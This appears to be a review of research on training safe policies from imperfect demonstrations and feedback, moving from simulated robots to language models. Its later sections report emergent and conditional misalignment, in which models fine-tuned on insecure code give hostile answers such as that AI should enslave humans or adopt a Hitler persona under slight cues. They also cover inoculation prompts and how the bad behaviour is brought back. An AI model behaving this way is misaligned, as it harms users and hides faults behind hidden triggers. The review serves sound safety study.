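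### Which part of the feedback makes PreSa safe?

Gong and colleagues also added errors to each kind of feedback on four BulletGym tasks. When they flipped 30% of the safety labels, the average cost rose from 0.09 to 1.49 on one task and from 0.72 to 1.41 on another. When they flipped 30% of the comparisons instead, the cost stayed within the limit on all four tasks, but the reward on one fell from 0.54 to 0.18. On these tasks, PreSa's safety depended mainly on the labels, and the comparisons mattered more for how well it did the task.

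Gong and colleagues tried removing pairs in which an unsafe segment was preferred to a safe one, along with pairs in which both segments were unsafe. Across the eight BulletGym tasks, average reward fell from 0.41 to 0.05 and average cost rose from 0.81 to 1.77. Having fewer pairs probably doesn't explain the whole drop, since PreSa did nearly as well with 2,000 pairs as with 10,000. They conclude that unsafe segments contain useful information about the task. The comparisons were about reward, so the test doesn't show what would happen if people compared safety in carefully chosen pairs.

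A smaller experiment used human feedback on two simulated driving tasks, crossing an intersection and making a U-turn. People labelled safety, compared task performance and, in separate sessions, gave general preferences that took both into account. Gong and colleagues trained CPL on the general preferences and PreSa on the safety labels and performance comparisons. Evaluators who didn't know which method they were watching judged 87% of PreSa's intersection runs and 83% of its U-turns to be safe, compared with 80% and 73% for CPL. For a method that learned a reward and a cost first, the figures were 70% and 55%.

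The results favour asking about safety separately, but each method had only ten runs for each of three training seeds. If that means 30 runs per task, PreSa had about two more safe runs than CPL at the intersection and three more on the U-turn, differences that could easily be due to chance.

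## Which use of feedback avoided unsafe actions best when tested side by side?

Poole and Lee tested all three routes on the same demonstrations. They used FMR on top of ReCOIL for the direct route, DVL for the reward route and CPL for the preference route, and ran ReCOIL without marks for comparison. Of these, FMR usually led to the fewest violations, but cloning only the safe demonstrations led to even fewer on four of the five tasks.

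### FMR, DVL and CPL on the same data

The table shows the results for the setting with the fewest safe demonstrations, which had 10 safe demonstrations and 50 imperfect ones. Each cell gives task performance, then the violation rate. Performance is the success rate for the two navigation tasks, PathM and PathBB, and the return as a share of the expert's for the other three.

| Task | ReCOIL, no marks | ReCOIL with FMR | DVL (marks as reward) | CPL (marks as preferences) |
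|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathM | 0.855, 0.150 | 0.947, 0.020 | 0.520, 0.308 | 0.565, 0.302 |
| PathBB | 0.592, 0.237 | 0.708, 0.097 | 0.400, 0.287 | 0.573, 0.273 |
| SlowSwim | 0.967, 0.018 | 1.002, 0.001 | 0.993, 0.056 | 1.000, 0.004 |
| SlowHop | 1.067, 0.157 | 0.986, 0.066 | 1.135, 0.248 | 0.995, 0.071 |
| SlowWalk | 0.746, 0.344 | 0.690, 0.165 | 0.943, 0.305 | 0.562, 0.414 |

FMR's lead is largest on PathM. In a run of 200 steps, a robot trained with FMR would spend about 4 steps in a hazard, and one trained with DVL or CPL would spend about 60.

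On SlowSwim, FMR and CPL both had almost no violations. On SlowHop, FMR's rate of 0.066 and CPL's 0.071 are too close to separate. Poole and Lee trained FMR on this task with two formulas that are identical when all the marks are bad, and got 0.066 with one and 0.061 with the other, so chance alone can produce a gap of 0.005. With more safe demonstrations, CPL was safer on SlowHop. Its violation rate was 0.024 against FMR's 0.047 with 25 safe demonstrations, and 0.022 against 0.029 with 50. FMR had a higher violation rate than CPL only in those two of the 15 combinations of task and amount of data. It had the lowest rate in 12 and tied with CPL in one.

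On SlowWalk, FMR had about half as many violations as DVL, but it earned only 69% of the expert's return, compared with 94% for DVL. With 25 safe demonstrations, the choice is easier because FMR's violation rate falls to 0.055 and its return rises to 93%, while DVL's violation rate is still 0.154.

DVL had more violations than ReCOIL trained without marks on every task except SlowWalk, and CPL had more on three of the five tasks. Marks are extra information that a learner could ignore, so adding them shouldn't make it less safe. Either DVL and CPL used the marks badly or they were weaker than ReCOIL to begin with.

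### How much of the lead comes from ReCOIL?

Poole and Lee also added FMR to other imitation methods, so we can see whether its lead depends on ReCOIL. This table gives violation rates with 25 safe and 50 imperfect demonstrations.

| Task | Cloning with FMR | DemoDICE with FMR | ReCOIL with FMR | DVL | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathM | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| PathBB | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
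| SlowSwim | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| SlowHop | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| SlowWalk | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.33 |

When added to plain cloning, FMR was safer than DVL only on PathM, and clearly safer than CPL only on PathM and SlowWalk. FMR did better when added to DemoDICE, but CPL still had fewer violations at hopping. The results therefore support combining ReCOIL with FMR more than they support the direct route in general.

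ReCOIL has an advantage that doesn't depend on marks, because it is told which demonstrations are the expert's and pulls the policy towards them. DVL and CPL can learn this only from the +1 marks that Poole and Lee put on every expert step. Poole and Lee did not run a cleaner experiment that would keep ReCOIL throughout and change only the added penalty, taking it from FMR, a value function or pairwise comparisons.

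### Cloning ten safe demonstrations and discarding the rest

A simpler option for an engineer with a small safe set and a large mixed one is to delete the mixed set. Poole and Lee test this in an appendix, comparing cloning and IQ-Learn trained on 10 randomly chosen expert demonstrations with ReCOIL and FMR trained on 10 expert and 50 imperfect ones. Each cell again gives performance, then the violation rate.

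| Task | Cloning, 10 safe | IQ-Learn, 10 safe | ReCOIL with FMR, 10 safe and 50 imperfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathM | 0.710, 0.167 | 0.801, 0.088 | 0.947, 0.020 |
| PathBB | 0.854, 0.068 | 0.883, 0.076 | 0.708, 0.097 |
| SlowSwim | 0.999, 0.0004 | 1.002, 0.0003 | 1.002, 0.0009 |
| SlowHop | 0.974, 0.014 | 0.973, 0.016 | 0.986, 0.066 |
| SlowWalk | 0.944, 0.071 | 0.769, 0.136 | 0.690, 0.165 |

Cloning the ten safe demonstrations led to fewer violations on every task except PathM, though both rates were close to zero on SlowSwim. The robot trained this way also reached the goal more often on PathBB and scored much higher on SlowWalk. On these tasks, adding the other 50 demonstrations and their marks made the robot perform worse.

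The harm from the imperfect set is even clearer when the learning method stays the same. On PathBB, cloning had a violation rate of 0.068 with the ten safe demonstrations alone. Adding the 50 imperfect ones raised it to 0.44, and FMR lowered it only to 0.33. On SlowHop, the imperfect set raised IQ-Learn's rate from 0.016 to 0.65, and FMR lowered it to 0.32. FMR did reduce violations, as Poole and Lee found throughout, but most of the violations it had to correct came from data that the engineers could have left out.

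More safe demonstrations did not always make up for the imperfect ones. On SlowHop, FMR and CPL had violation rates of 0.029 and 0.022 with 50 safe and 50 imperfect demonstrations, while cloning ten safe demonstrations alone gave a rate of 0.014. That is close to the rate of the hopper's expert demonstrations, about 0.01.

In the hazard example too, a policy cloned from the ten expert demonstrations always goes around the hazard, while FMR at its default strength, using all 60 demonstrations, still cuts through it 35% of the time.

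Poole and Lee instead conclude from this test that feedback lets a learner benefit from imperfect data that resembles the desired behaviour. They emphasise that ReCOIL with FMR beat or matched the expert-only learners on PathM and SlowSwim, the two tasks with high overlap. Their conclusion fits PathM, but on SlowSwim ten safe demonstrations were already enough, so the imperfect data had nothing to add.

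### Why imperfect demonstrations help on one task and hurt on others

*Theoretical Analysis of Offline Imitation With Supplementary Dataset* works out when extra data of lower quality makes cloning worse. The paper compares the expert's average total reward, V^E, with that of the cloned policy. If the learner clones only the expert's N_E runs, the shortfall is at most proportional to

$$\frac{|S|\,H^2}{N_E}$$

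where |S| is the number of states and H the number of steps in a run. If it clones all N runs together, and a share η of them come from the expert, the bound becomes

$$(1-\eta)\,(V^{E} - V^{\beta}) + \frac{|S|\,H^2 \log N}{N}$$

where V^β is the average total reward of the imperfect demonstrators. The second term shrinks as the data grow, because a larger set covers more states. The first term doesn't shrink. With 10 expert runs out of 60, η is one sixth, so if the imperfect demonstrators earn 60 points less than the expert, the first term is 50 points however many runs of this kind the engineers collect. The paper proves that in some tasks a loss of this size is unavoidable.

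Adding imperfect demonstrations to the expert's harms cloning when they contain wrong actions in states that the safe demonstrations also pass through, because cloning then averages the two. If the imperfect demonstrators never visit the expert's states, the guarantee is the same as for cloning the expert alone. If they are as good as the expert, the extra data helps.

The paper's experiments fit this account. The researchers tested on four simulated robots, using one expert run and a larger set of supplementary runs. Cloning all the runs scored better than cloning the expert run alone when the supplementary runs came from an agent's training history, but worse when many of them visited the expert's states with noise added to the actions.

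Poole and Lee's tasks differ in the same way. On PathBB, the safe demonstrations and most of the imperfect ones take different routes out of the same starting area, so they conflict from the start. On SlowHop, almost all the imperfect demonstrations begin along the same path, and Poole and Lee say that overriding such a dominant behaviour takes a large amount of feedback. On PathM, the safe and imperfect demonstrations more often take the same action.

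The imperfect data likely improved on the expert set on PathM because it shows how to recover from steering errors. Agreement alone doesn't explain the improvement. The safe corridor is narrow, and a small steering error takes the robot into an area where none of the ten safe demonstrations went. The clone of those ten failed to reach the goal in 29% of its runs. The imperfect demonstrations cross that area, and the evaluator gave good marks to the parts that head back towards the middle. On PathBB, few imperfect runs head for the bottom route, so a robot can learn little from them about getting back to it.

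This explanation is an inference, because Poole and Lee did not measure recoveries. They could test it by starting the trained robots slightly off the safe route and counting how many return.

If the explanation is right, engineers should use the two sets in different states. *How to Leverage Diverse Demonstrations in Offline Imitation Learning* (2024) proposes a method called ILID that does this. It copies the expert exactly in states the expert visited, and clones selected actions from the imperfect set only in other states. A reviewer's marks could help select those actions, since a mark of −1 would rule out a supposed recovery that drives through a hazard. The harm that Poole and Lee found on PathBB and SlowHop comes largely from states both sets share, where ILID would ignore the imperfect set.

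### Marks, settings and training runs

Apart from the choice of ReCOIL, several details of Poole and Lee's comparison affect how much weight it can bear.

The methods did not receive quite the same marks, because DVL and CPL had extra +1 marks on expert steps, which FMR received only on SlowWalk. Other ways of coding the same information might have helped DVL and CPL more. For example, Poole and Lee could have given expert steps a 0 for DVL and used only the bad marks, so that longer safe routes would not score higher than shorter ones.

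For the swimmer, hopper and walker, the bad marks came from the same speed violations that the violation rate counts, so the learners had error-free information about what the test would measure. A person would miss some violations and mark some harmless steps as bad. Only the navigation marks came from a human evaluator. FMR had a clear lead over DVL and CPL there, which is encouraging, but the result covers only one style of marking on two maps.

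**The methods had different amounts of tuning.** Poole and Lee chose FMR's strength and credit window on PathBB with 10 safe demonstrations, which is also one of the reported test conditions. They doubled the strength for the walker. For CPL, they tested 120 combinations of settings on PathM, PathBB and the walker. DVL mostly used ReCOIL's settings, so it probably had the least chance to do well. CPL did best on the swimmer and the hopper, which they hadn't used to choose its settings, so a lack of tuning probably doesn't explain its weak results elsewhere.

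Each method had five training runs, which can be enough to establish a large gap. If two methods were equally good, all five runs of one would beat all five runs of the other only once in 252 experiments. The published averages don't show whether the runs separated this cleanly, and the large spreads beside them mostly describe differences between single episodes. For example, PathM's success rate with FMR is 0.947 ± 0.224, and 0.224 is √(0.947 × 0.053), the spread of any yes-or-no outcome with that average. A gap like 0.020 against 0.302 is very unlikely to be chance, but gaps of 0.02 or less could easily be.

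**All the actions in the comparison came from a fixed list, which suits FMR.** CPL also works with continuous actions, but Poole and Lee have not tried FMR with them. They attribute CPL's poor result on the walker to the walker's 729 action combinations.

### Choosing whole runs or learning from comparisons

No replication of Poole and Lee's comparison appears to have come out by early December 2026. Smaller comparisons favour different methods. In the ReNeg experiments, a simulated car stayed on the road longer when it learned from bad examples than when it ignored them. Burnwal and colleagues found a cost critic safer overall than weighted cloning or a preference-learned reward. Gong and colleagues found that PreSa no longer learned safe behaviour once they removed the task-performance comparisons that an unsafe segment had won.

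The largest test of discarding against a preference method comes from Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*. They used 15 simulated tasks in which robots run, reach goals, press buttons or move in circles. A policy counted as safe if its average cost per run stayed within a budget of 20 or 25, so a "safe" policy could still commit some violations. Their method has four steps:

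1. It learns a safety value V(s) for each state from comparisons of which of two segments is safer, using the Bradley–Terry model.
2. It averages V over every state in a run to give the run a score.
3. It keeps the runs above a threshold, which it sets with the help of 200 runs that carry a yes-or-no label for "over budget".
4. It clones the runs it has kept.

The threshold comes with a statistical guarantee where the data allow one. The method has at most a 10% chance of certifying a selection in which more than 25% of the runs are unsafe. It could certify a selection on only 4 of the 15 tasks. On the others, it kept a cautious selection and marked it as uncertified.

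The table compares this method with several alternatives, including CPL trained on the same comparisons.

| Information about safety | Use | Tasks within budget, of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Clone everything | 2 |
| True label on every run | Clone the safe runs | 12 |
| True label on every segment | Clone the safe segments | 2 |
| Comparisons and 200 run labels | Select runs, then clone | 12 |
| 200 run labels only | Select runs, then clone | 11 |
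| Comparisons only | Select runs, then clone | 4 |
| Comparisons only | CPL | 4 |
| True cost of every step | CDT, a sequence model told which cost to aim for | 5 |

Haroon and Fleming stress that their selection method was safe on 12 tasks and CPL on only 4, and say that supervision which works for choosing data fails as a direct training signal. But their method had the 200 absolute labels as well as comparisons. When they set the threshold with further comparisons instead, it was safe on only 4 tasks, the same as CPL. A classifier trained on the 200 labels alone was safe on 11. So the absolute labels seem to account for most of the difference, as we would expect if a comparison can show which run is safer but not whether either is safe enough.

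On one goal-reaching task with a cost budget of 25, the selection method was the only one of the three to stay within budget, but it also had the lowest reward. Its reward was 7.2 and its cost 8.7, compared with 17.5 and 36.9 for cloning all the demonstrations and 14.2 and 40.7 for CPL.

Haroon and Fleming also explain why giving unsafe steps less weight can fail over long runs. Suppose 20% of the runs are safe throughout, and in the rest the demonstrator takes the safe action with probability 0.7 at each step. Safe actions then make up 76% of the data. A policy cloned from all of it would complete 20 steps without a violation about 0.4% of the time (0.76²⁰). Giving safe actions 20 times the weight of unsafe ones raises the probability of a safe action to 0.984 per step, so the policy would complete 20 steps without a violation 73% of the time, but 100 steps only 21% of the time. A policy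 cloned only from the fully safe runs would have no violations over any number of steps.

Dropping every unsafe *step* would also give 100% in this example, so the argument is against weights that reduce the influence of unsafe actions without removing it. It also applies to FMR at moderate strengths, because the policy still has some probability of taking a marked action at every step.

Cloning safe runs did not always produce a safe policy. On the swimming task, only 14.5% of the selected runs were over budget, yet the policy cloned from them had an average cost of 58.9 against a budget of 20. Even a policy cloned from truly safe runs had a cost of about 37. Policies cloned from truly safe runs also went over budget on two other tasks, so better labels would not have kept cloning within budget on these tasks. Haroon and Fleming computed all the comparisons and labels from the simulator's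 costs, so their results don't show how human mistakes would affect the ranking.

### Whole runs or segments?

Beck (2025), in *SFO*, tested all three routes on the same AI feedback and reached a different conclusion about what to discard. The task was to swing a pendulum upright and keep it there. Each of 500 recordings had 300 steps from a competent controller and 300 from one that drove the pendulum downwards, in random order. Beck cut the recordings into segments and asked GPT-4o, a model that can interpret images, whether the pendulum was upright or had moved across the screen. Beck then turned the answers into a probability of success for each segment and used these probabilities in several ways.

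| Use of the feedback | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (clone everything) | 33% |
| Drop weak segments, weight the others, then clone | 73% |
| Drop weak segments only by their own score, not the next segment's | 13% |
| Select whole recordings, then clone | 13% |
| As a reward | 27% |
| As preferences between segments | 0% |

Selecting whole recordings could not work because half of each recording was bad. In Haroon and Fleming's data, by contrast, between 9% and 52% of the runs were safe from start to finish, so whole runs could be kept. Whether to discard whole runs or only segments therefore depends on how the bad behaviour is spread through the data.

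Beck's best method also dropped any segment that came just before a bad one. Without this rule, success fell from 73% to 13%. Keeping such segments may also explain why cloning safe segments worked so poorly for Haroon and Fleming. A reviewer who discards segments should probably also discard those that lead up to a violation.

Beck calls the study preliminary, and it measured success rather than safety. The percentages match 11 of 15 successful training runs for weighted cloning, 4 of 15 for reward and 0 of 15 for preferences. The reward result is also weak evidence against using feedback as a reward, because the same algorithm succeeded only 27% of the time even with the true rewards. Beck suggests that the preference method failed because GPT-4o has difficulty reasoning over several image sequences at once.

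### Labels and pairs on a robot arm

In *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*, Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared individual labels with pairs on OpenVLA, a larger robot model that turns images and instructions into movements. A person watched the robot and took over when it was about to fail. The researchers labelled the ten steps before each takeover as bad and the person's corrections as good. They then used these data to improve a model that already succeeded in an average of 40.5% of trials across four simulated tasks.

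Cloning the data with the corrections included reached 39.0%, and giving the corrections extra weight reached 39.5%. A method that compared good and bad stretches in pairs reached 41.5%. KTO, which learns from a good or bad label on each example and has a loss of the same shape as PreSa's safety loss, reached 43.5%. Xia and colleagues' version of KTO reached 48%. Their version gives more weight to good actions that the model still predicts badly and to bad actions that it still comes close to copying.

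They prefer individual labels because a fair pair needs a good and a bad action from the same situation, and a robot that has knocked something over can't easily go back and try again. When they created the bad action in each pair by adding random noise to the model's own actions, success fell to 37%, presumably because such errors don't resemble the robot's real ones.

Each task had 50 trials, so the two-point difference between KTO and the pairwise method could be due to chance. When a physical robot arm had to fit a square block onto a stick, Xia and colleagues' method succeeded in 17 of 20 trials and the pairwise method in 15. Xia and colleagues did not count unsafe movements in either test.

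## Do the same answers hold for language models?

Dropping the unsafe demonstrations worked well on most of Poole and Lee's robot tasks, but the case for it is weaker for language models. Users can ask a model for things that its safe examples never covered, so the model also needs examples of how to respond to unsafe requests. Keeping unsafe examples can also do more harm in a language model than in a robot, because a few thousand of them can make the model behave badly on unrelated subjects.

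### Text as a set of demonstrations

A language model predicts the next *token*, a word or part of a word, from the text before it. The text so far is the state, the next token is the action and the model is the policy. The usual training loss is the behavioural cloning loss, and the people who wrote the text are the demonstrators. A model trained on web pages therefore learns to produce insults, false claims and people's home addresses about as often as similar pages contain them.

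People usually judge a whole response rather than each token. Gong and colleagues point out that fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more specific dataset) typically treats each response as a separate decision, whereas a robot's early errors affect what happens later. Value functions therefore matter less for a chatbot, and a one-step penalty like FMR's loses little by ignoring later effects.

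This changes when the model works as an agent that edits files and runs commands over many steps. If the model deletes a backup at step 3 and needs that backup at step 40, a bad mark on step 40 comes too late, as it did in the corridor. A bad mark on the whole run discourages the deletion but also the other 39 steps.

### Labelling good and bad text

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, compared five ways of using feedback during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. They trained small models, with 124 million parameters, on 3.3 billion tokens each. The models had to avoid offensive text, avoid personal information or follow a style guide for Python code. A program scored every sentence or line of the training data, and the researchers used the scores as follows:

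- **Filtering** dropped documents with a low average score and repeated the rest to fill the same training budget.
- **Conditional training** put a special "good" or "bad" token before each sentence or line. When the trained model wrote text, the researchers started it with the "good" token.
- **Unlikelihood** cloned the good sentences and used the unlikelihood loss on every token of the bad ones.
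- **Two weighting methods** gave sentences with higher rewards more weight in the cloning loss. One of them first subtracted an estimate of the expected reward.

Conditional training lowered the average toxicity of the models' text from 0.0141 to 0.0011, on a scale from 0 to 1. It also most consistently balanced avoiding bad text with keeping the model capable. Filtering came first or second at avoiding bad text on all three tasks. But on personal information and Python style, it moved the model's output furthest from that of GPT-3, a much larger model that the researchers used as a standard of capability. Filtering did better than conditional training on a test of writing working programs.

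Unlikelihood worked well against offensive text but helped only slightly on the other two tasks. The weighting methods did little better than ordinary cloning. Their weights are always positive, so the models still cloned the bad sentences.

In the hazard example, labelling would do no better than dropping the passages the reviewer marked as bad. After a "good" label, the policy would be the same as if she had dropped them, and it would still copy any violations she missed.

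Korbak and colleagues attribute labelling's advantage over filtering to what the model learns from the bad text. An offensive sentence still contains grammar and facts, and a model that trains on it under a "bad" label can use them in its good sentences. Some of the advantage may also come from precision. The labels applied to sentences while the filter removed whole documents, and labelling sentences worked much better than labelling documents.

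Korbak and colleagues then ran ten rounds in which another language model wrote prompts designed to provoke bad text. Labelling and filtering were the most robust methods overall, although unlikelihood was the most robust against offensive text and the least robust for personal information. Every model's score was still getting worse after ten rounds.

Labels worked better when used from the start of training than when added later. On the personal information test, where lower scores are better, a model pretrained with labels scored 0.0013. A model trained on half the data by ordinary cloning and then with feedback scored 0.0018, or 0.0023 when the feedback stage was shorter. The same programs scored the training data and the results, so the labels gave nearly perfect information about the test, as they did for several of the simulated robots.

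### Written feedback as a label

A label can contain more detail than "good" or "bad". Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, note that "redundant but correct" and "compact but has many typos" might both become a score of 0.8, although they describe different faults. Their method puts the written comment before the instruction and trains the model to produce the response that received that comment. At test time, the user supplies the comment they would like to give the response, such as "accurate and clear".

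With unlimited data, the trained model would give response o to instruction x, under comment c, with probability

$$\pi(o \mid x, c) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(o \mid x)\; p(c \mid x, o)$$

where π_ref is the model that produced the responses and p(c | x, o) is how likely the reviewer is to make that comment. Cederborg and colleagues combined marks with a policy by a similar multiplication. In the hazard example, suppose the reviewer says "good" after 80% of safe actions and 20% of unsafe ones. The products for going round, cutting through and turning back are 0.16, 0.15 and 0.04, so a robot asked for "good" behaviour still cuts through 43% of the time. Asking for praise can't correct a reviewer who often praises the wrong thing.

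Luo and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, using comments from GPT-5-nano. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 27.0% |
| Written feedback, fixed set of responses | 28.8% |
| Keep only correct responses, then clone | 30.4% |
| GRPO, a method that practises for numerical rewards | 38.4% |
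| Written feedback, then practice with new comments | 38.7% |

On the fixed set, dropping the wrong answers worked slightly better than keeping them with comments. Most of the improvement came from having the model write new responses and receive comments on them.

The model learned to follow the comments. On one of the five sets of problems, it solved 68.5% when prompted for work that deserved praise and 17.1% when the prompt contained a harsh criticism. Luo and colleagues take this as evidence that bad examples need not limit a model's best performance. The tests did not measure safety. In a safety test, the second result would be worrying, because it would mean that the network retains bad behaviour that the right prompt can bring out.

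### KTO: marks without pairs

Labelling looked weaker in *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu et al., 2024), which used it to fine-tune larger models. The paper compared it with DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), which applies the Bradley–Terry model to pairs of whole responses. GPT-4 judged the results on helpfulness, harmlessness and brevity. DPO matched or beat labelling at every model size, but the difference was statistically significant only for models with at least 13 billion parameters.

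KTO's loss has the form that PreSa later adapted for safety labels, but it applies to whole responses instead of segments. Let r be the logarithm of how many times more likely the model in training makes a response than a fixed reference model does. If z is an estimate of the average r over the model's own responses, the loss before any weighting is

$$L_{\text{good}} = 1 - \text{sigmoid}\big(\beta(r - z)\big), \qquad L_{\text{bad}} = 1 - \text{sigmoid}\big(\beta(z - r)\big)$$

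A bad response starts with a loss of 0.5 if r and z are both 0. If β is 0.1, the usual setting, and training lowers the response's log-probability by 50, the loss falls to about 0.007 and the factor that scales KTO's gradient falls to about 3% of its starting value. In a 200-token response, that drop makes each token only about 22% less likely on average, so KTO soon nearly stops lowering the probability of a bad response.

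Ethayarajh and colleagues also tried replacing the sigmoid with a straight line, which in effect gives bad responses a negative weight. Accuracy on a set of hard reasoning tasks fell from 52.6% to 6.1%. This is direct evidence from a language model that a penalty on bad examples needs a limit.

The sigmoid also flattens in the other direction, so KTO barely learns from a bad response that the model has come to favour strongly. This protects the model from some incorrect labels, but Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that KTO may also fail to learn from examples that are difficult and important.

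To compare training on individual marks with training on pairs, the researchers split each pair and marked the preferred response good and the other bad. KTO matched or beat DPO in models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. In one test, a model solved 53.5% of school mathematics problems after KTO and 40.0% after DPO. It still solved 50.0% when KTO used only one response from each pair, which halved the data and removed the comparisons. Another model trained with KTO did better than its DPO counterpart even after the researchers discarded 90% of the good responses and gave the rest more weight.

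These results agree with Xia and colleagues' robot-arm experiments, in which individual labels did at least as well as pairs. This is encouraging for a reviewer who mostly marks responses as bad and has no good responses to pair with them. But most of the tests measured accuracy or general quality rather than safety. Ethayarajh and colleagues usually give good responses at least as much total weight as bad ones, but suggest that giving bad responses more weight may work better for preventing toxic text. Splitting pairs into individual labels also assumes that every rejected response is bad, which they call naive. For safety, assuming that every preferred response is good would be more dangerous.

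### Why filtering can leave a model less prepared

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) tested filtering and labelling in a larger model, with 1.7 billion parameters. Classifiers scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful). To make harmful text safer, other language models rewrote moderately harmful passages with explanations and context, turned the worst passages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request, and turned those dialogues into educational articles about ethics.

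They also kept some harmful text and inserted a warning token at 5% of the positions in it. When a model trained this way generates text, a search procedure considers several continuations at each step and discards the half most likely to be followed by the warning token.

After pretraining, all the models learned to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and they all looked safe. The researchers then trained them further on ordinary school mathematics, which weakened the refusals, and measured how often the models complied with harmful requests.

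| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten harmful text added | 33.6% |
| Refusals added as well | 25.1% |
| Ethics articles added as well | 20.0% |
| Warning tokens added as well | about 8% |

Filtering alone made the model slightly less safe. Maini and colleagues think this is because a model that has never seen harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. That may not be the whole explanation, since filtering also removes other knowledge. Korbak and colleagues found that filtering made their models more robust. However, they measured whether a model produced bad text, not whether it refused requests, and they didn't weaken the models with further training.

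Robots that learn only from careful demonstrators have a similar coverage problem, but a chatbot's users can choose its state, and some deliberately choose a dangerous one.

Much of the improvement came from new examples of good behaviour in those states. A refusal is a correction because it shows what the model should do when someone asks for malware. Maini and colleagues credit the ethics articles with the largest gain, but they report that the articles lowered the rate by 5.1 percentage points and the refusals lowered it by 8.5.

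Warning tokens, which are closer to a reviewer's marks, also helped a lot, but mainly when introduced early in training. When the researchers used them only in fine-tuning, about 30% of harmful requests succeeded after the mathematics training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) likewise finds that adding synthetic text to pretraining improves a model's later behaviour and complements fine-tuning, with little effect on general abilities.

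### How a narrow fault becomes a broad one

A robot that imitates unsafe driving learns to drive unsafely, but a language model trained to imitate unsafe code may also start to behave badly in unrelated ways, such as praising Nazis. *Emergent Misalignment* first reported this in 2025, and *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account.

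Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new coding tasks. It also gave harmful or hostile answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to 20% of a set of ordinary questions unrelated to code. The original model never gave such answers. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models hardly showed the effect. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that training on insecure code also made Qwen3.5, a model with 397 billion parameters, less aligned.

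Betley and colleagues think the spread depends on the intent the examples imply, as well as on what they contain. Models trained on secure code did not misbehave, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user in the examples had openly asked for it, for instance to teach a class. An assistant trying to harm the user might write code with hidden flaws, and training on many such examples may make the model act like that kind of assistant in general.

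Those models trained only on unsafe examples, whereas an imperfect set also contains safe ones. Mixing in safe examples seems to help on ordinary questions, but the model can still misbehave when a prompt resembles the unsafe data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, the model gave bad answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions. But when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembles the coding data, the rate was 25%. With only 20% insecure code, the rate on these prompts was still 22%.

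The cue can be very slight. GPT-4o was trained on recipes, 20% of which were for poisonous fish dishes and the rest harmless. It then gave no bad answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were bad when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

Training on safe examples afterwards was more effective. A model trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations gave bad answers only 0.41% of the time with the Python prompt. That was still about ten times its rate without the prompt.

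### Changing how the examples are framed

If the implied intent causes the spread, engineers can keep the unsafe examples and change the intent they imply. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) do this by putting an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every unsafe example in training, then leaving it out when people use the model. This greatly reduced the broad misbehaviour caused by training on insecure code and on two other datasets. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) calls it the leading defence against this spread.

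Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction works by making the unsafe answer less surprising. Cloning pushes the model towards a demonstrated line in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that line. If the instruction raises p for an insecure line from 0.05 to 0.90, the push falls from 0.95 to 0.10, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. The instruction has to describe the fault. A similar prompt about writing code, which mentioned no errors, had no such effect.

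The inoculated models still wrote insecure code without the instruction. This general instruction limits how far the fault spreads but doesn't remove it, so an engineer who also wants secure code needs another way to handle the examples.

Inoculation has the same weakness as labelling, because the unsafe behaviour stays in the network and depends on context. Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculated models also misbehaved under harmless instructions, such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". In another experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on innocent-looking personal answers that together matched Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the format of the training data. Most inoculated models almost never did so, but when the researchers restored the training instruction, nearly all their answers named Hitler.

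A prompt can bring the behaviour back without looking like the training instruction. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the strongest such prompts produce internal network activity close to that produced by the training instruction. Similarity in this activity predicted a prompt's strength better than similarity in wording did.

Using the model's own answers as training data reduces the problem in some models. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly, under an instruction to do so. When they later restored that instruction, 21.6% of the model's answers to other questions were bad if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. Qwen3-32B showed no benefit in a similar test. Including written reasoning in the training data also helped but did not solve the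 problem.

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to make the boundary firmer with a new token with no other meaning. They first trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents explaining that AI systems may behave badly when this token is present and behave well otherwise. They then fine-tuned it on risky medical, financial and sports advice with the token in the prompt.

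Without the token, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time and behaved badly on other subjects 17% of the time, compared with 49% and 41% for a model that had the same prompts but not the documents. The first model still picked up harmless features of the same data, such as answering in German. However, an ordinary inoculation prompt reduced the risky advice further. The results also did not carry over reliably to a smaller and a larger model, and prompts similar to those in fine-tuning brought some of the bad behaviour back.

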